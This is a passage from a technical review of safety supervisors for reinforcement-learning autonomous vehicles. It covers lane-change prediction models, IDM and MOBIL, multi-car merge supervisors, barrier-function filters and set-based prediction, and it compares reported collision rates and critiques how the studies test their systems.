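Researchers who study inverse problems, in which hidden causes are reconstructed from measurements, call this kind of test an "inverse crime". *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) describes it as using the same theoretical ingredients to generate artificial data and to interpret them. The researchers who coined the term warned that it makes success trivial, but Wirgin questions whether it always does and whether researchers should always avoid it. For a supervisor, a shared-model test is a sensible first step because a failure would reveal a fault in the projection or the replacement rules, though a success reveals little about human drivers.

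*Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (2020) compared a safety controller that guarded only against the predicted actions of a human-driven car with one that guarded against every action it could take. When the prediction was perfect, the first controller avoided collisions almost as well as the second and interfered less. The supervisor in Chen and colleagues' experiment had a perfect prediction by design.

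Chen and colleagues also assumed that all drivers are alike. *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers* (2022) explains that a car that treats everyone as risk-neutral may drive too close to an aggressive driver. With a cautious driver, it may end up in a standoff in which each waits for the other to move.

### Drivers generated by a different model

A fairer test would simulate the surrounding drivers with a different model from the one the supervisor uses, vary the starting positions and speeds, and include real people's decisions. No study described here has tested the regret-based supervisor this way, but several have tested other driving systems this way.

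In *BARK*, Bernhard, Esterle and colleagues (2020) measured what happens when traffic departs from the prediction. Their ego vehicle had to change lanes on a crowded urban road. The other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a widely used formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the distance to the car ahead. At first, these cars kept the three-second following distance that the ego vehicle's planner expected. The researchers then cut this distance by 20%, 40% and 80%, and ran 600 scenarios at each setting. Collisions rose with the size of the error, and they rose faster for a reinforcement-learning agent trained among the original drivers than for a planner that searched through possible futures. The test changed only one constant in the formula, and human drivers can differ from a model in many more ways.

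Yan and colleagues come closer to testing a supervisor like that of Chen and colleagues. They used CARLA to simulate a two-lane road with aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. In a harder version, drivers in the next lane could force their way in when the ego vehicle came near. The probability of this was one in nine for aggressive drivers, one in 27 for cautious ones and zero for normal ones. The table gives the share of test runs that ended without a collision.

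| System | Ordinary traffic | Forced lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised agent | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| Rule-based driver takes over in danger | 89.1% | 78.1% |
| Checker that tries actions in order of value | 100% | 38.0% |
| The same checker with altered lane rules | 100% | 87.5% |
| Yan and colleagues' own system | 100% | 92.9% |

Yan and colleagues could thus learn almost nothing from a perfect record in ordinary traffic about how the checker would cope with drivers who break its assumptions. The checker used safe following distances and no model of human decisions, so its failure does not count directly against the regret model. The altered lane rules are still instructive, because one change counts a car near the line between the lanes as being in both. This addresses the situation that a 0.7-second projection handles worst, when another car has begun to pull out but has not yet arrived.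 Because the changes were tested together, the experiment does not show how much this one contributed.

Yan and colleagues' own system had no collisions while training among the forced lane changes, but crashed in 7.1% of the test runs afterwards. Zero collisions in training, the main evidence for Chen and colleagues' guarantee, therefore does not rule out a substantial crash rate later. The forced lane changes were random events triggered by distance, though, and real drivers presumably look before they move. The 38.0% shows how fragile the checker is, but is not an estimate of its crash rate on a real road.

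Other agents with supervisors have come close to zero collisions without reaching it. *Automated Lane Change Strategy using Proximal Policy Optimization-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports an average collision rate of 0.5% in testing, even though its supervisor replaced every action it predicted would be catastrophic. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) reports two collisions in 400 runs in medium traffic, which is also 0.5%, though the paper prints the rate as 0.05. The paper adds that an earlier method achieved zero collisions only after its settings were carefully tuned, and that such tuning is hard to transfer to new environments.

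### Recorded drivers and learned drivers

Using recordings of real traffic removes the need to choose a driver model. *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (2019) replayed the recorded path of every car except the ego vehicle. The other cars therefore move as people drove them, but they cannot react to the ego vehicle. If it slows down where the recorded car did not, the car behind may hit it, although a real driver would have braked. The paper presents this as a harder test than real traffic, but preferable to inventing rules for the other drivers.

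Crash rates in such replays tend to be high. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) tested its agent among recorded drivers from the US-101 motorway. The agent had a crash ratio of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for a standard algorithm that limits expected cost. Bernhard and colleagues replaced seven different sets of cars in a recording of a German merge, where drivers from the two lanes take turns. A planner that predicted the other drivers with IDM got through without a collision for only one of the seven. We can't tell from either result how many of the crashes an attentive human driver would have prevented.

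Replay is still useful for testing a lane-change predictor if researchers test prediction separately from control. They can stop a recording just before a driver decides, run the model and compare its prediction with what the driver did. The recorded cars can't react to the ego vehicle, but this matters only when the supervisor acts on the prediction, because until then the ego vehicle has done nothing different from the recorded car. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark for driving software, notes that a simulation quickly diverges from the recording once the tested car behaves differently. The benchmark therefore also offers cars that react according to IDM.

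The choice of driver model can reverse the results. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the IDM cars with cars controlled by a neural network trained on real driving, and scored the same driving programs in both kinds of traffic on a set of difficult scenes. PDM-Closed, a rule-based program that plans with IDM, fell from 75.19 points to 67.33. Diffusion-Planner, which learned from human driving, rose from 68.83 to 75.70 and overtook it. Peng and colleagues suggest that rule-based programs had benefited from the simplified traffic. A program did better among drivers who followed its own model, which looks like the problem with Chen and colleagues' experiment on the scale of a whole benchmark.

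The new traffic may instead favour Diffusion-Planner, which uses the same type of neural network as the simulated drivers. But PlanTF, a learned program of a different type, gained even more, rising from 60.34 to 73.41. The recorded human drivers provide better evidence that the new traffic is more realistic. When Peng and colleagues put the original human trajectory through the same tests, it scored only 68.80 among the IDM cars but 85.85 among the learned ones. The IDM cars are a poor stand-in for human traffic, since real human driving scored below a rule-based program among them.

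Researchers have not settled on what makes a simulated driver realistic. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) distinguishes simulated drivers that match the statistics of real traffic from those that react plausibly to the ego vehicle's actions. A supervisor needs the second kind, because its replacement actions create situations that recordings of real traffic may not contain.

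### Human drivers in the surrounding cars

The most direct test would have people drive the surrounding cars in linked simulators while the supervised agent drives among them. *Safety with Agency* (2025) studied a safety filter with human participants, but they drove the supervised car on a simulated racetrack with one opponent.

An alternative that needs fewer resources is to fit a driver model to people interacting with each other, then use it to test a supervisor that predicts with a different model. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023) describes a model that could serve this purpose. In it, a driver keeps to a plan until the perceived risk rises above one personal threshold or stays below another for some time. With thresholds fitted to 18 people who had driven in pairs, the simulated drivers collided in 29 of 990 trials, while the people themselves collided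 in 28 of 990. Unlike the drivers in Chen and colleagues' experiment, these simulated drivers sometimes misjudge a gap, so a supervisor tested with them would encounter such errors.

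## Supervising several automated cars at a motorway merge

The supervisors described so far each check one automated car. At a merge, several automated cars may have to act at once. A car on the merge lane needs a gap before the lane ends, and a car on the through lane may have to slow down to open one. Whether an action is safe for one car then depends on what the supervisor lets the others do.

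In *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021) trained a group of automated cars to handle a motorway merge and gave them a shared supervisor. Although the team included all four researchers who developed the regret-based supervisor, it used two standard traffic formulas to predict human drivers and did not compare the formulas with the regret model. The human-driven cars were simulated.

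Every 0.2 seconds, each automated car chooses among the same five kinds of action as in the two-lane experiment. The cars run copies of one policy network, and each receives the average of its own reward and its neighbours' rewards, so a car on the through lane can gain reward by making room. In one example from the paper, a through-lane car slows down, another car merges in front of it, and the first car speeds up again once it has a safe following distance.

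### Checking one car at a time

If each car can take five actions, N cars have 5^N joint actions: 25 for two cars, 15,625 for six and nearly ten million for ten. Testing one joint action is easy, because the supervisor only has to project all the cars forward and look for a conflict. But if it finds one, it may have to search many other combinations for a safe replacement before the next decision is due 0.2 seconds later.

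Chen and colleagues avoid this search by checking the cars one after another, starting with those that have the least room for error. The supervisor ranks them by a priority index:

priority = merge term + distance term + headway term + small random number

The merge term is 0.5 for a car on the merge lane and 0 for any other car. The distance term is the fraction of the merge lane that the car has driven, and is 0 on the through lane. The headway term is −ln(d / (1.2 · v)), where d is the distance to the car ahead in metres and v is the car's speed in metres per second. It is positive if the car is less than 1.2 seconds behind the car ahead. The random number only breaks ties.

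At 25 metres per second, a car travels 30 metres in 1.2 seconds. A car that is 60% of the way along the merge lane and 30 metres behind the next car scores 0.5 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.1. A through-lane car following at 15 metres scores 0.69, so its turn comes later. If it were following at 8 metres, it would score 1.32 and go first.

The supervisor takes the car at the top of the list and projects its proposed action over the prediction horizon. It predicts the human drivers with the traffic formulas, and assumes that automated cars further down the list will repeat their previous action. If the projected paths stay far enough apart, the car may carry out its proposal. Otherwise, the supervisor picks the replacement action

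a′ = the action a with the largest value of [ min over k of d(a, k) ]

where d(a, k) is the safety margin at step k of the horizon. In words, it finds the tightest moment that each available action would lead to, and chooses the action whose tightest moment leaves the most room. The supervisor then fixes that car's path and checks the next car against it. Six cars need at most 30 tests instead of 15,625.

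This rule improves on the fixed replacement rules of 2019, which did not compare alternatives, but it still strongly favours braking. The margin for an action that stays in lane is the distance to the car ahead, while the margin for a lane change is the smallest distance to the cars ahead and behind in both lanes. Slowing down leaves at least as much room to the car ahead as changing lanes does, so on a literal reading the rule would hardly ever choose a lane change when slowing down is possible. The margin for slowing down also ignores the car behind. This omission matters less in simulation, where drivers brake reliably, than it would on a road.

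The method also cannot guarantee a safe action for every car, because the supervisor does not revise earlier decisions. A car near the top of the list may take the only gap that would have kept a later car safe. The later car then gets the action with the largest margin, even if that margin is too small. Searching all joint actions might have found a combination that was safe for both.

### Predicting human drivers with IDM and MOBIL

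To predict how hard a human driver will accelerate or brake, the supervisor uses IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model mentioned earlier. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced it to reproduce the kinds of traffic jam observed on German motorways. Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, give the formula as

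dv/dt = a · [ 1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)² ]

s* = s₀ + v · T + v · Δv / (2 · √(a · b))

The driver's speed is v and the desired speed is v₀. The maximum acceleration is a, and the exponent δ sets how quickly acceleration falls as the driver approaches the desired speed. The last term in the brackets slows the car when the gap to the car ahead, s, is small compared with the desired gap s*. The desired gap is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance covered in a preferred following time T, and an amount that depends on the closing speed Δv and a comfortable braking rate b.

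MOBIL, which stands for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane change", decides whether a driver changes lanes. It uses the accelerations that IDM gives before and after the change, and sets two conditions:

ã_n ≥ −b_safe

(ã_c − a_c) + p · [ (ã_n − a_n) + (ã_o − a_o) ] > Δa_th

Here c is the driver considering the change, n is the car that would be behind c in the new lane, and o is the car behind c in the old lane. A tilde marks the acceleration after the change. The upper line is the safety condition, which forbids a change that would force the new follower to brake harder than b_safe. The lower line is the incentive condition, which requires the driver's own gain in acceleration, plus the neighbours' gains or losses multiplied by a politeness factor p, to exceed a threshold. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* explains that the politeness factor covers behaviour from purely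 egoistic to cooperative.

Suppose a human driver on the merge lane is travelling at a steady 20 m/s behind a car moving at the same speed, with nobody following on that lane. The through lane is clear except for an automated car 40 m behind the human driver, approaching at 25 m/s. For illustration, the human-driven car and the automated car both have v₀ = 30 m/s, a = 1.5 m/s², b = 2 m/s², T = 1.5 s, s₀ = 2 m and δ = 4.

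If the human driver pulls out, the automated car's desired gap is

s* = 2 + 25 × 1.5 + 25 × 5 / (2 × √3) = 75.6 metres

and its acceleration becomes 1.5 × [1 − 0.48 − (75.6 / 40)²] = −4.6 m/s². The human driver would gain 1.2 m/s² on the open lane.

Whether MOBIL predicts a lane change now depends on the type of driver. *StylePredict* (2020) gives conservative drivers a politeness of p = 0.5, a threshold of 0.2 m/s² and a safe limit of 3 m/s². With these settings the human driver would stay, because 4.6 m/s² exceeds the limit. Aggressive drivers have p = 0, no threshold and a limit of 9 m/s², so the human driver would go. At these speeds, the aggressive driver accepts any gap above about 30 metres. The conservative driver needs about 65 metres, because politeness rules out smaller gaps even though the safety condition is met at 48 metres. For gaps between about 30 and 65 metres, a supervisor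 that assumes the wrong type of driver predicts the wrong decision. Chen and colleagues gave all human drivers the simulator's default settings.

The example also shows that IDM drivers brake much harder than necessary. Braking at a steady 0.3 m/s² would avoid contact, but the formula gives 4.6 m/s² because they brake to restore the full following distance at once. Treiber and Kesting acknowledge that IDM drivers overreact when another car cuts in and leaves a very small gap. An automated car that cuts in too closely is therefore less likely to cause a crash among IDM drivers than among people who react late or not at all.

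MOBIL is the weaker of the two models for this purpose. In the earlier comparison on real motorway recordings, it did little better than guessing. It also has no term for the end of a merge lane. Chen and colleagues admit that this sometimes causes their simulated human drivers to wait on the ramp, and that the model does not suit motorway merges.

### Collisions and speeds by traffic density

The simulated road was 520 metres long with a 100-metre merge lane, and the cars started at 25 to 27 metres per second. Light traffic had one to three automated cars and one to three human-driven ones, medium traffic had two to four of each, and dense traffic had four to six automated cars and three to five human-driven ones. The human drivers followed IDM and MOBIL, the same formulas the supervisor used to predict them, but with 5% random noise in their acceleration and steering.

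Chen and colleagues trained the cars separately for each prediction horizon and then tested them. The table gives collision rates at each traffic density, with the average speed and the supervisor's computing time in dense traffic.

| Prediction horizon | Light | Medium | Dense | Speed, dense | Time per decision, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 0% | 7% | 16% | 21.7 m/s | – |
| 3 steps (0.6 s) | 0% | 3% | 14% | 22.5 m/s | 15 ms |
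| 6 steps (1.2 s) | 0% | 1% | 3% | 22.6 m/s | 23 ms |
| 7 steps (1.4 s) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22.6 m/s | 26 ms |
| 8 steps (1.6 s) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22.7 m/s | 28 ms |
| 9 steps (1.8 s) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 23.0 m/s | 31 ms |
| 10 steps (2.0 s) | 0% | 0% | 3% | 22.5 m/s | 36 ms |
| 12 steps (2.4 s) | 0% | 0% | 5% | 21.3 m/s | 39 ms |
| 14 steps (2.8 s) | 0% | 1% | 5% | 21.8 m/s | 50 ms |

The researchers recommend eight or nine steps and used eight in their other tests. A decision takes 28 milliseconds, about a seventh of the time available. They suggest running the supervisor on a roadside station that observes the human-driven cars and receives the automated cars' proposals by radio, so communication would have to fit in the remaining time.

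Each rate seems to come from about 90 test runs, 30 for each of three random seeds. Zero collisions in 90 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the table cannot show that eight steps are better than ten. Grouping the horizons gives stronger evidence. In dense traffic, horizons of seven to nine steps had no collisions in about 270 runs, while the three longer horizons had about a dozen.

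The cars drove faster with supervision. In medium traffic, the average speed rose from 20.3 metres per second without a supervisor to 24.1 with the eight-step version. In light traffic, it rose from 23.5 to either 25.7 or 27.7, as the paper's tables disagree. Chen and colleagues point out that crashes end training runs early, so a supervised agent gets more practice. The gain in speed may therefore come more from better training than from the supervisor's actions during the merge.

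Other methods did worse in dense traffic. Three learning algorithms without a supervisor had collision rates between 18% and 52%. Model predictive control, which plans by optimising over predicted movements, had a collision rate of 40%, even though it predicted human drivers with the same two formulas. Chen and colleagues attribute this to noise and to differences between the planner's model of the cars and the simulator's.

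The paper's test of the reward casts doubt on how much the supervisor achieves alone. In medium traffic, lowering the weight of the collision penalty from 200 to 10 raised the collision rate from zero to 10%. The paper does not say whether the supervisor was running, but it probably was, because the average speed at a weight of 200 matches the eight-step supervisor's 24.08 metres per second. If so, the supervisor failed to keep a less cautious agent from crashing.

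### Why shorter and longer horizons do worse

A supervisor with a short horizon detects conflicts too late to prevent them. Suppose a car is closing on another at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs a gap of at least 10 metres to slow to the other car's speed without hitting it. If the supervisor predicts only 0.6 seconds ahead and tests only for contact, it detects the conflict at 6 metres, when a crash is already unavoidable. With a horizon of 1.6 seconds, it detects the conflict at 16 metres, which leaves enough room to brake. In general, the horizon must be at least half the time the car needs to brake away the difference in speed, which is one second here.

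Chen and colleagues blame the problems with longer horizons on uncertainty about the human drivers, which accumulates from step to step. A constant error of 0.5 m/s² in a car's predicted acceleration makes its predicted position wrong by 0.6 metres after 1.6 seconds and by 2 metres after 2.8 seconds. The supervisor then predicts conflicts that would not happen and makes the cars drive more cautiously than necessary.

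Caution explains the lower speeds better than it explains the extra collisions. The replacement rule may account for some of those collisions, because it gives a predicted conflict 2.8 seconds away the same weight as one 0.4 seconds away. When the supervisor predicts several conflicts, a doubtful distant one can determine which action it chooses. The supervisor also projects a single decision over the whole horizon, although each car can revise its decision every 0.2 seconds, and it assumes that cars lower on the list repeat their last action. Both assumptions become less realistic as the horizon grows. The paper does not test these explanations separately.

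### Other supervisors for merging

Liu, Dang and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Highway Merging in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same replacement rule to one automated car among 6 to 15 simulated human drivers. With only one car's five actions to check, the supervisor needs no priority list. It again predicted the human drivers' behaviour with IDM and MOBIL, the same formulas that controlled them in the simulation.

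Prediction horizons of seven and nine steps gave no collisions at any traffic density. With a horizon of three steps, there were no collisions in light traffic, but 10% of runs in medium traffic and 7% in dense traffic ended in one. Seven steps also gave higher speeds than nine at every density, for example 25.0 against 24.5 metres per second in dense traffic. This agrees with the results for several cars, but the evidence is weak because each test had only 30 runs, so zero collisions is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. The unsupervised agent collided in 17% of runs in light traffic and in none in medium traffic, which is hard to explain except by chance.

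PPO, one of the algorithms run without a supervisor, also had no collisions in dense traffic, but it had learned to avoid them by driving slowly. Its average speed was 11.2 metres per second, less than half that of the supervised car. Collision rates are therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding speeds.

A different design, described in *Prediction-aware and Reinforcement Learning based Altruistic Cooperative Driving* (Valiente, Razzaghpour and colleagues, 2022), looks four seconds ahead but gives distant predictions less weight. For each proposed action, the system predicts the time to collision at every step and averages these values with weights that fall exponentially with distance in time, so a slightly low value late in the forecast has little effect. It masks the action if the average is below a safe threshold or if any single value is below a critical one. The agent then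 proposes its next choice from the remaining actions. If none remain, the system executes the action with the highest average.

The system predicts other cars' movements by extrapolating their speed and heading from the previous two seconds with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for continuing a pattern in data. It does not model the drivers' decisions, so it probably cannot foresee a lane change before the car begins to turn. The human drivers were again simulated with conservative, moderate and aggressive versions of IDM and MOBIL, but the test was fairer than the merging experiments described above because the predictor did not use those formulas. Valiente and colleagues report that the system was safer and more efficient than earlier ones.

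Their agents are also more explicitly cooperative, because each automated car's objective includes the rewards of nearby automated and human-driven cars. An angle φ sets the weights, which are cos φ for the car's own reward and sin φ for the others' rewards, with cars further away counting for less. At φ = 0 only the car's own reward counts, and at 45 degrees both weights are equal.

More recent work gives the cars more information about each other. In *Z-Merge* (2025), a roadside unit sends the automated cars information about traffic in different zones of the merge, and the cars both change lanes and adjust the gaps between them. Its human drivers are simulated. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) leaves traffic shared with human drivers to future work.

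### Barrier functions for connected cars

All these supervisors test actions from a short list, and none comes with a proof that the cars will stay safe. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) offers such a proof for cars that communicate with each other. Its filter adjusts acceleration and steering continuously and lets all the cars decide at the same time. The tests were simulations on maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection. Neither is a motorway merge, but entering a roundabout is a similar task.

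The filter uses a control barrier function, which measures the remaining safety margin and may shrink by only a limited fraction per step. Many existing filters use the current distance between cars as this margin, but this can leave a fast car with no acceptable action, and the guarantee is then lost. A filter is recursively feasible if an acceptable action is certain to exist at every future step.

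Xu and colleagues achieve this by measuring a different distance. At each step, the filter predicts how the cars would move if they all braked to a standstill along their routes, and takes the smallest distance that would occur before they stopped. For a single car approaching a stationary obstacle, this is the current distance minus the stopping distance, as in the earlier example. A car that starts in the safe set therefore always has at least one acceptable control, which is to brake as predicted. The filter executes the acceptable control closest to the agent's proposal, so it is a form of projection.

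The margin between two moving cars depends on both cars' actions. The filter therefore divides the permitted loss of margin between them and gives the larger share to a car that is approaching the other. The pair remains safe as long as each car stays within its share, and neither needs the other's chosen action. Each car needs only one broadcast of the others' states and routes per step. Dividing the loss removes both the 5^N combinations and the priority list, but the filter then rejects some safe joint actions in which one car would use more than its share and the other less.

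Xu and colleagues challenged the filter with ten policies from early in training, which drove fast and crashed often. They ran these policies with 16 cars on the roundabout and 12 at the intersection. The table compares several filters on the same policies. Collisions include contact with lane boundaries, and a fallback means a car switches to full braking along its route.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Cars reaching their exit per second | Fallbacks per 1,000 car-steps | Time per step |
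|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 0.87 | – | – |
| Barrier condition one step ahead | 0.61 | 0.91 | – | 8.0 ms |
| Full braking whenever a proposal fails | 0 | 1.18 | 65.7 | 12.3 ms |
| Xu and colleagues' filter | 0 | 1.20 | 3.3 | 12.6 ms |
| The same filter on one central computer | 0 | 1.21 | 7.4 | 80.6 ms |

The filter removed all collisions and let 38% more cars reach their exits. Looking ahead to a standstill prevented the collisions, because the one-step version used the same exact outlines of cars and lanes and still had crashes. Simply braking whenever a proposal failed was just as safe and almost as efficient, but it made the cars fall back on full braking twenty times as often.

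With 50 cars on the roundabout, the filter averaged 8 milliseconds per step, well within the 100 milliseconds between decisions. It is this fast because each car checks only the neighbours it could reach before both have stopped. The central version took more than 100 milliseconds with 20 or more cars.

The absence of collisions is not very surprising, because the simulated cars followed exactly the equations that the proof assumes. The proof also requires every car to cooperate and to broadcast its state and route without delay. Real cars will deviate from these equations, and human drivers do not broadcast their routes.

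Xu and colleagues compared the filtered cars with human drivers, but the two never shared the road. They took recordings of 1,264 human-driven vehicles on the roundabout, covering 115 kilometres, and replaced each vehicle with an automated car that entered at the same time and followed the same route. The automated cars used policies that had trained further with the filter running. The median travel time fell by 14%, from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, and there were no collisions. The ride was rougher, with about four times as much jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

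The automated cars saved most of this time by entering the roundabout through smaller gaps. Human drivers had a 50% chance of entering ahead of a circulating car that was 3.9 seconds away, and the automated cars had the same chance when it was 1.4 seconds away. The filter has no rule about right of way, so it permits an entry that forces the circulating car to brake, in one case from 8.8 to about 3 metres per second. An automated car in the same fleet can be relied on to brake, but a human driver with the right of way may not expect to have to.

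## Checking against every motion other drivers could make

Every model of human drivers' decisions is sometimes wrong. With set-based prediction, the supervisor does not have to guess which decision a driver will make, because it computes all the positions the other car could reach within stated physical and legal limits. It accepts a proposed action only if the ego vehicle stays clear of all these positions and can still brake to safety afterwards. If no action passes, it runs a fail-safe manoeuvre it has verified in advance.

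### How the set of positions grows

Koschi and Althoff, in *SPOT* (2017), describe a program that computes these sets. It starts from the grip of the tyres, which limits how quickly a car can speed up, slow down or turn. If a car's acceleration in any direction is at most a_max, then after t seconds the car must be inside a circle. The centre is the point it would have reached at constant velocity, and the radius is

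r(t) = ½ · a_max · t²

For a good dry road, SPOT sets a_max to 8.0 m/s². The radius is then 2.0 metres after 0.7 seconds, which is the regret-based supervisor's prediction horizon, and 29 metres after 2.7 seconds. The supervisor adds the car's length and width to this.

A circle with a radius of 29 metres covers every lane of a motorway, so SPOT shrinks it by assuming that cars stay on the road, do not reverse, do not exceed the speed limit by more than 20%, and have limited engine power. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020), which describes a later version, assumes that above 7 m/s a car's maximum forward acceleration is inversely proportional to its speed. A car travelling at 30 m/s can then accelerate at no more than 1.9 m/s². After 2.7 seconds, it can be at most about 6.5 metres ahead of where it would have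 been at constant speed, or 29 metres behind if it brakes fully. Each limit removes only the positions a car could not reach without breaking it, so the remaining set still contains every motion that obeys all the limits.

These limits barely restrict sideways movement. A car accelerating sideways at 8 m/s² could cross a 1.5-metre gap to a car in the next lane in 0.6 seconds. A supervisor that relied on physics alone could almost never approve driving alongside another car.

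### The safe distance

SPOT solves this problem with traffic law. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep a sufficient distance from the car ahead, and German law forbids them to endanger following traffic when they change lanes. SPOT therefore leaves out any lane change that would put another car closer to the ego vehicle than the safe distance. This is the gap a following car needs to stop without a collision if the leading car brakes as hard as it can. If both cars can brake equally hard, it is

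d_safe = (v_f² − v_l²) / (2 · a_max) + v_f · t_react

where v_f is the speed of the following car, v_l the speed of the leading car and t_react the follower's reaction time. The first term is the difference between the two braking distances. The second is the distance the follower covers before it starts to brake.

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, use a reaction time of 0.32 seconds and maximum braking of 11.5 m/s². For a car travelling at 30 m/s behind one at 25 m/s, the safe distance is

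(900 − 625) / 23 + 30 × 0.32 = 12.0 + 9.6 = 21.6 metres

The braking figure is optimistic. With SPOT's 8.0 m/s² for a good dry road, the distance would be 26.8 metres. A high acceleration limit makes the sets of possible positions larger, which is cautious, but it also shortens the calculated safe distance, which is risky if the ego vehicle can't brake that hard.

Because of the legal assumption, the set also leaves out some sudden lane changes. In the two-lane scenario, with a car at 12.5 m/s behind one at 5.56 m/s, SPOT assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which gives a safe distance of 11.6 metres. Pulling out ten metres ahead would break the rule, so SPOT does not predict it. If a driver starts to do so anyway, SPOT adds the positions the car could reach in its new lane, and the ego vehicle can try to regain a safe distance. Koschi and Althoff hold the other driver solely responsible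 for any collision that follows.

The regret model was meant to predict exactly this manoeuvre. The number of such manoeuvres the set leaves out depends on the assumed reaction time. SPOT's 2020 version assumes one second by default, which raises the safe distance in the example to about 20 metres if the braking limit stays at 8 m/s². It would then also exclude an immediate lane change into a 17.3-metre gap, the point at which the regret model begins to predict a lane change.

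In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) call the aim of such checks legal safety, meaning that the ego vehicle must not cause an accident, though other drivers may still crash into it.

### Keeping a fail-safe manoeuvre ready

The sets grow so quickly that almost any long plan eventually runs into one. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, avoid verifying the whole plan. An ordinary planner first proposes a comfortable motion based on what other drivers will most likely do. The supervisor then finds the last point in this motion from which the car could still escape, whatever the others do within the assumed limits. From that point it plans a fail-safe manoeuvre, which must avoid all the predicted positions and end in the safe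 set, for example at a standstill in a suitable place.

The car may start the motion only after the supervisor has verified both parts. While the car drives the first part, the supervisor tries to verify a new plan in the same way. If it succeeds, the car switches to the new plan; otherwise, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre it already has. A car that starts with a verified plan therefore always has one, as long as the other drivers stay within the assumed limits.

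Koschi and Althoff tried this on a BMW in a car park in 2018. The car drove at 2 m/s, and every 1.6-second plan ended in a stop. When a pedestrian blocked the way, no new plan passed the check, so the car completed the previous one and stopped in front of the pedestrian. When the pedestrian walked off a few seconds later, a new plan passed and the car could continue.

### A learned driver in recorded motorway traffic

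Krasowski and colleagues combined set-based prediction with reinforcement learning. They used highD, a dataset with 5.1 hours of traffic recorded at six places on German motorways. For each task, they removed one car from a recording and put the agent in its place. The agent had about 12.5 seconds to reach the spot where that car ended up. They trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest.

The agent chooses between moving left, moving right and continuing in its lane. For each choice, a planner generates possible paths up to 2.7 seconds long, allowing two seconds for a lane change, and adds full braking at the end. The car never follows this braking section, which is used only to check whether it could still stop safely. The supervisor compares the paths with SPOT's sets and masks the unsafe choices. If no choice passes, it switches on an adaptive cruise control that provably keeps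 a safe distance from the car ahead. This is the fail-safe manoeuvre on the motorway, so the ego vehicle need not stop unless the car ahead does.

The researchers trained two kinds of neural network, one with a memory of earlier states and one without. They trained each kind with and without the supervisor, then tested all four agents with the supervisor on and off.

| Supervisor in training | Supervisor in testing | Goals reached, with memory | Goals reached, no memory | Collisions caused |
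|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 95.0% | 97.1% | 1.3% and 0.8% |
| No | Yes | 87% | 87% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 87.5% | 75.4% | 0% |
| Yes | No | about 70% | about 36% | 23% and 27% |

The goal rates in the last row are approximate because Krasowski and colleagues give them only as reductions of 25% and 62%. Where two collision rates appear, the first is for the network with memory.

With the supervisor in both training and testing, collisions fell from about 1% to zero, but the agents missed many more goals. Krasowski and colleagues say the supervised agents' ability to reach the goal was comparable to the others'. That is fair for the network with memory, but hardly for the one without, whose share of missed goals rose from 3% to 25%.

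The cross-tests show that the safety came from the supervisor. Agents that trained with it crashed in about a quarter of tests without it, because it had kept them from encountering dangerous situations during training. Agents that trained without the supervisor caused no collisions once it was switched on, and they reached 87% of their goals. Agents trained in simulation, where crashes harm nobody, therefore need the supervisor only after training.

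### Why the supervised agents missed more goals

Krasowski and colleagues report that the agents drove more cautiously than human drivers in dense traffic, where the predicted sets leave little free space. Blocked lane changes cannot account for the whole loss, because the recorded drivers averaged 0.1 lane changes per scenario, so at least 90% of the tasks needed none. An agent that stayed in its lane and kept pace with the removed car would have reached at least 90% of its goals, more than either agent trained and tested with the supervisor did.

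The safe distance may explain much of the rest. The original drivers sometimes followed more closely than the formula allows, and the supervised agents never did. The goal area was only as large as the removed car, so an agent that drove 1 m/s slower for 12 seconds would finish 12 metres behind and miss it. This would also fit the researchers' finding that the agents and the human drivers had almost identical average speeds. Arriving 12 metres behind another driver would not matter on a real journey, so the goal rate probably overstates how much the supervisor would hinder driving in practice.

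The collision rate has the opposite problem. Krasowski and colleagues excluded scenarios in which another car caused the collision, for example by running into the back of the ego vehicle. This was reasonable because recorded cars cannot react, but a cautious supervisor may make such collisions more common in a replay. The paper does not report how many occurred with and without the supervisor. The collision rates of zero therefore show that the ego vehicle caused no collisions, as legal safety requires, but not how often human drivers would have hit a car that drove this way.

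### What the check cost in computing time

An average training step took 49 times as long with the supervisor (5.46 seconds) as without it (0.112 seconds), but Krasowski and colleagues state that training took 16 times as long. The two figures agree if the 16 refers to total training time, because the supervised agents needed a third as many steps (one million instead of three million).

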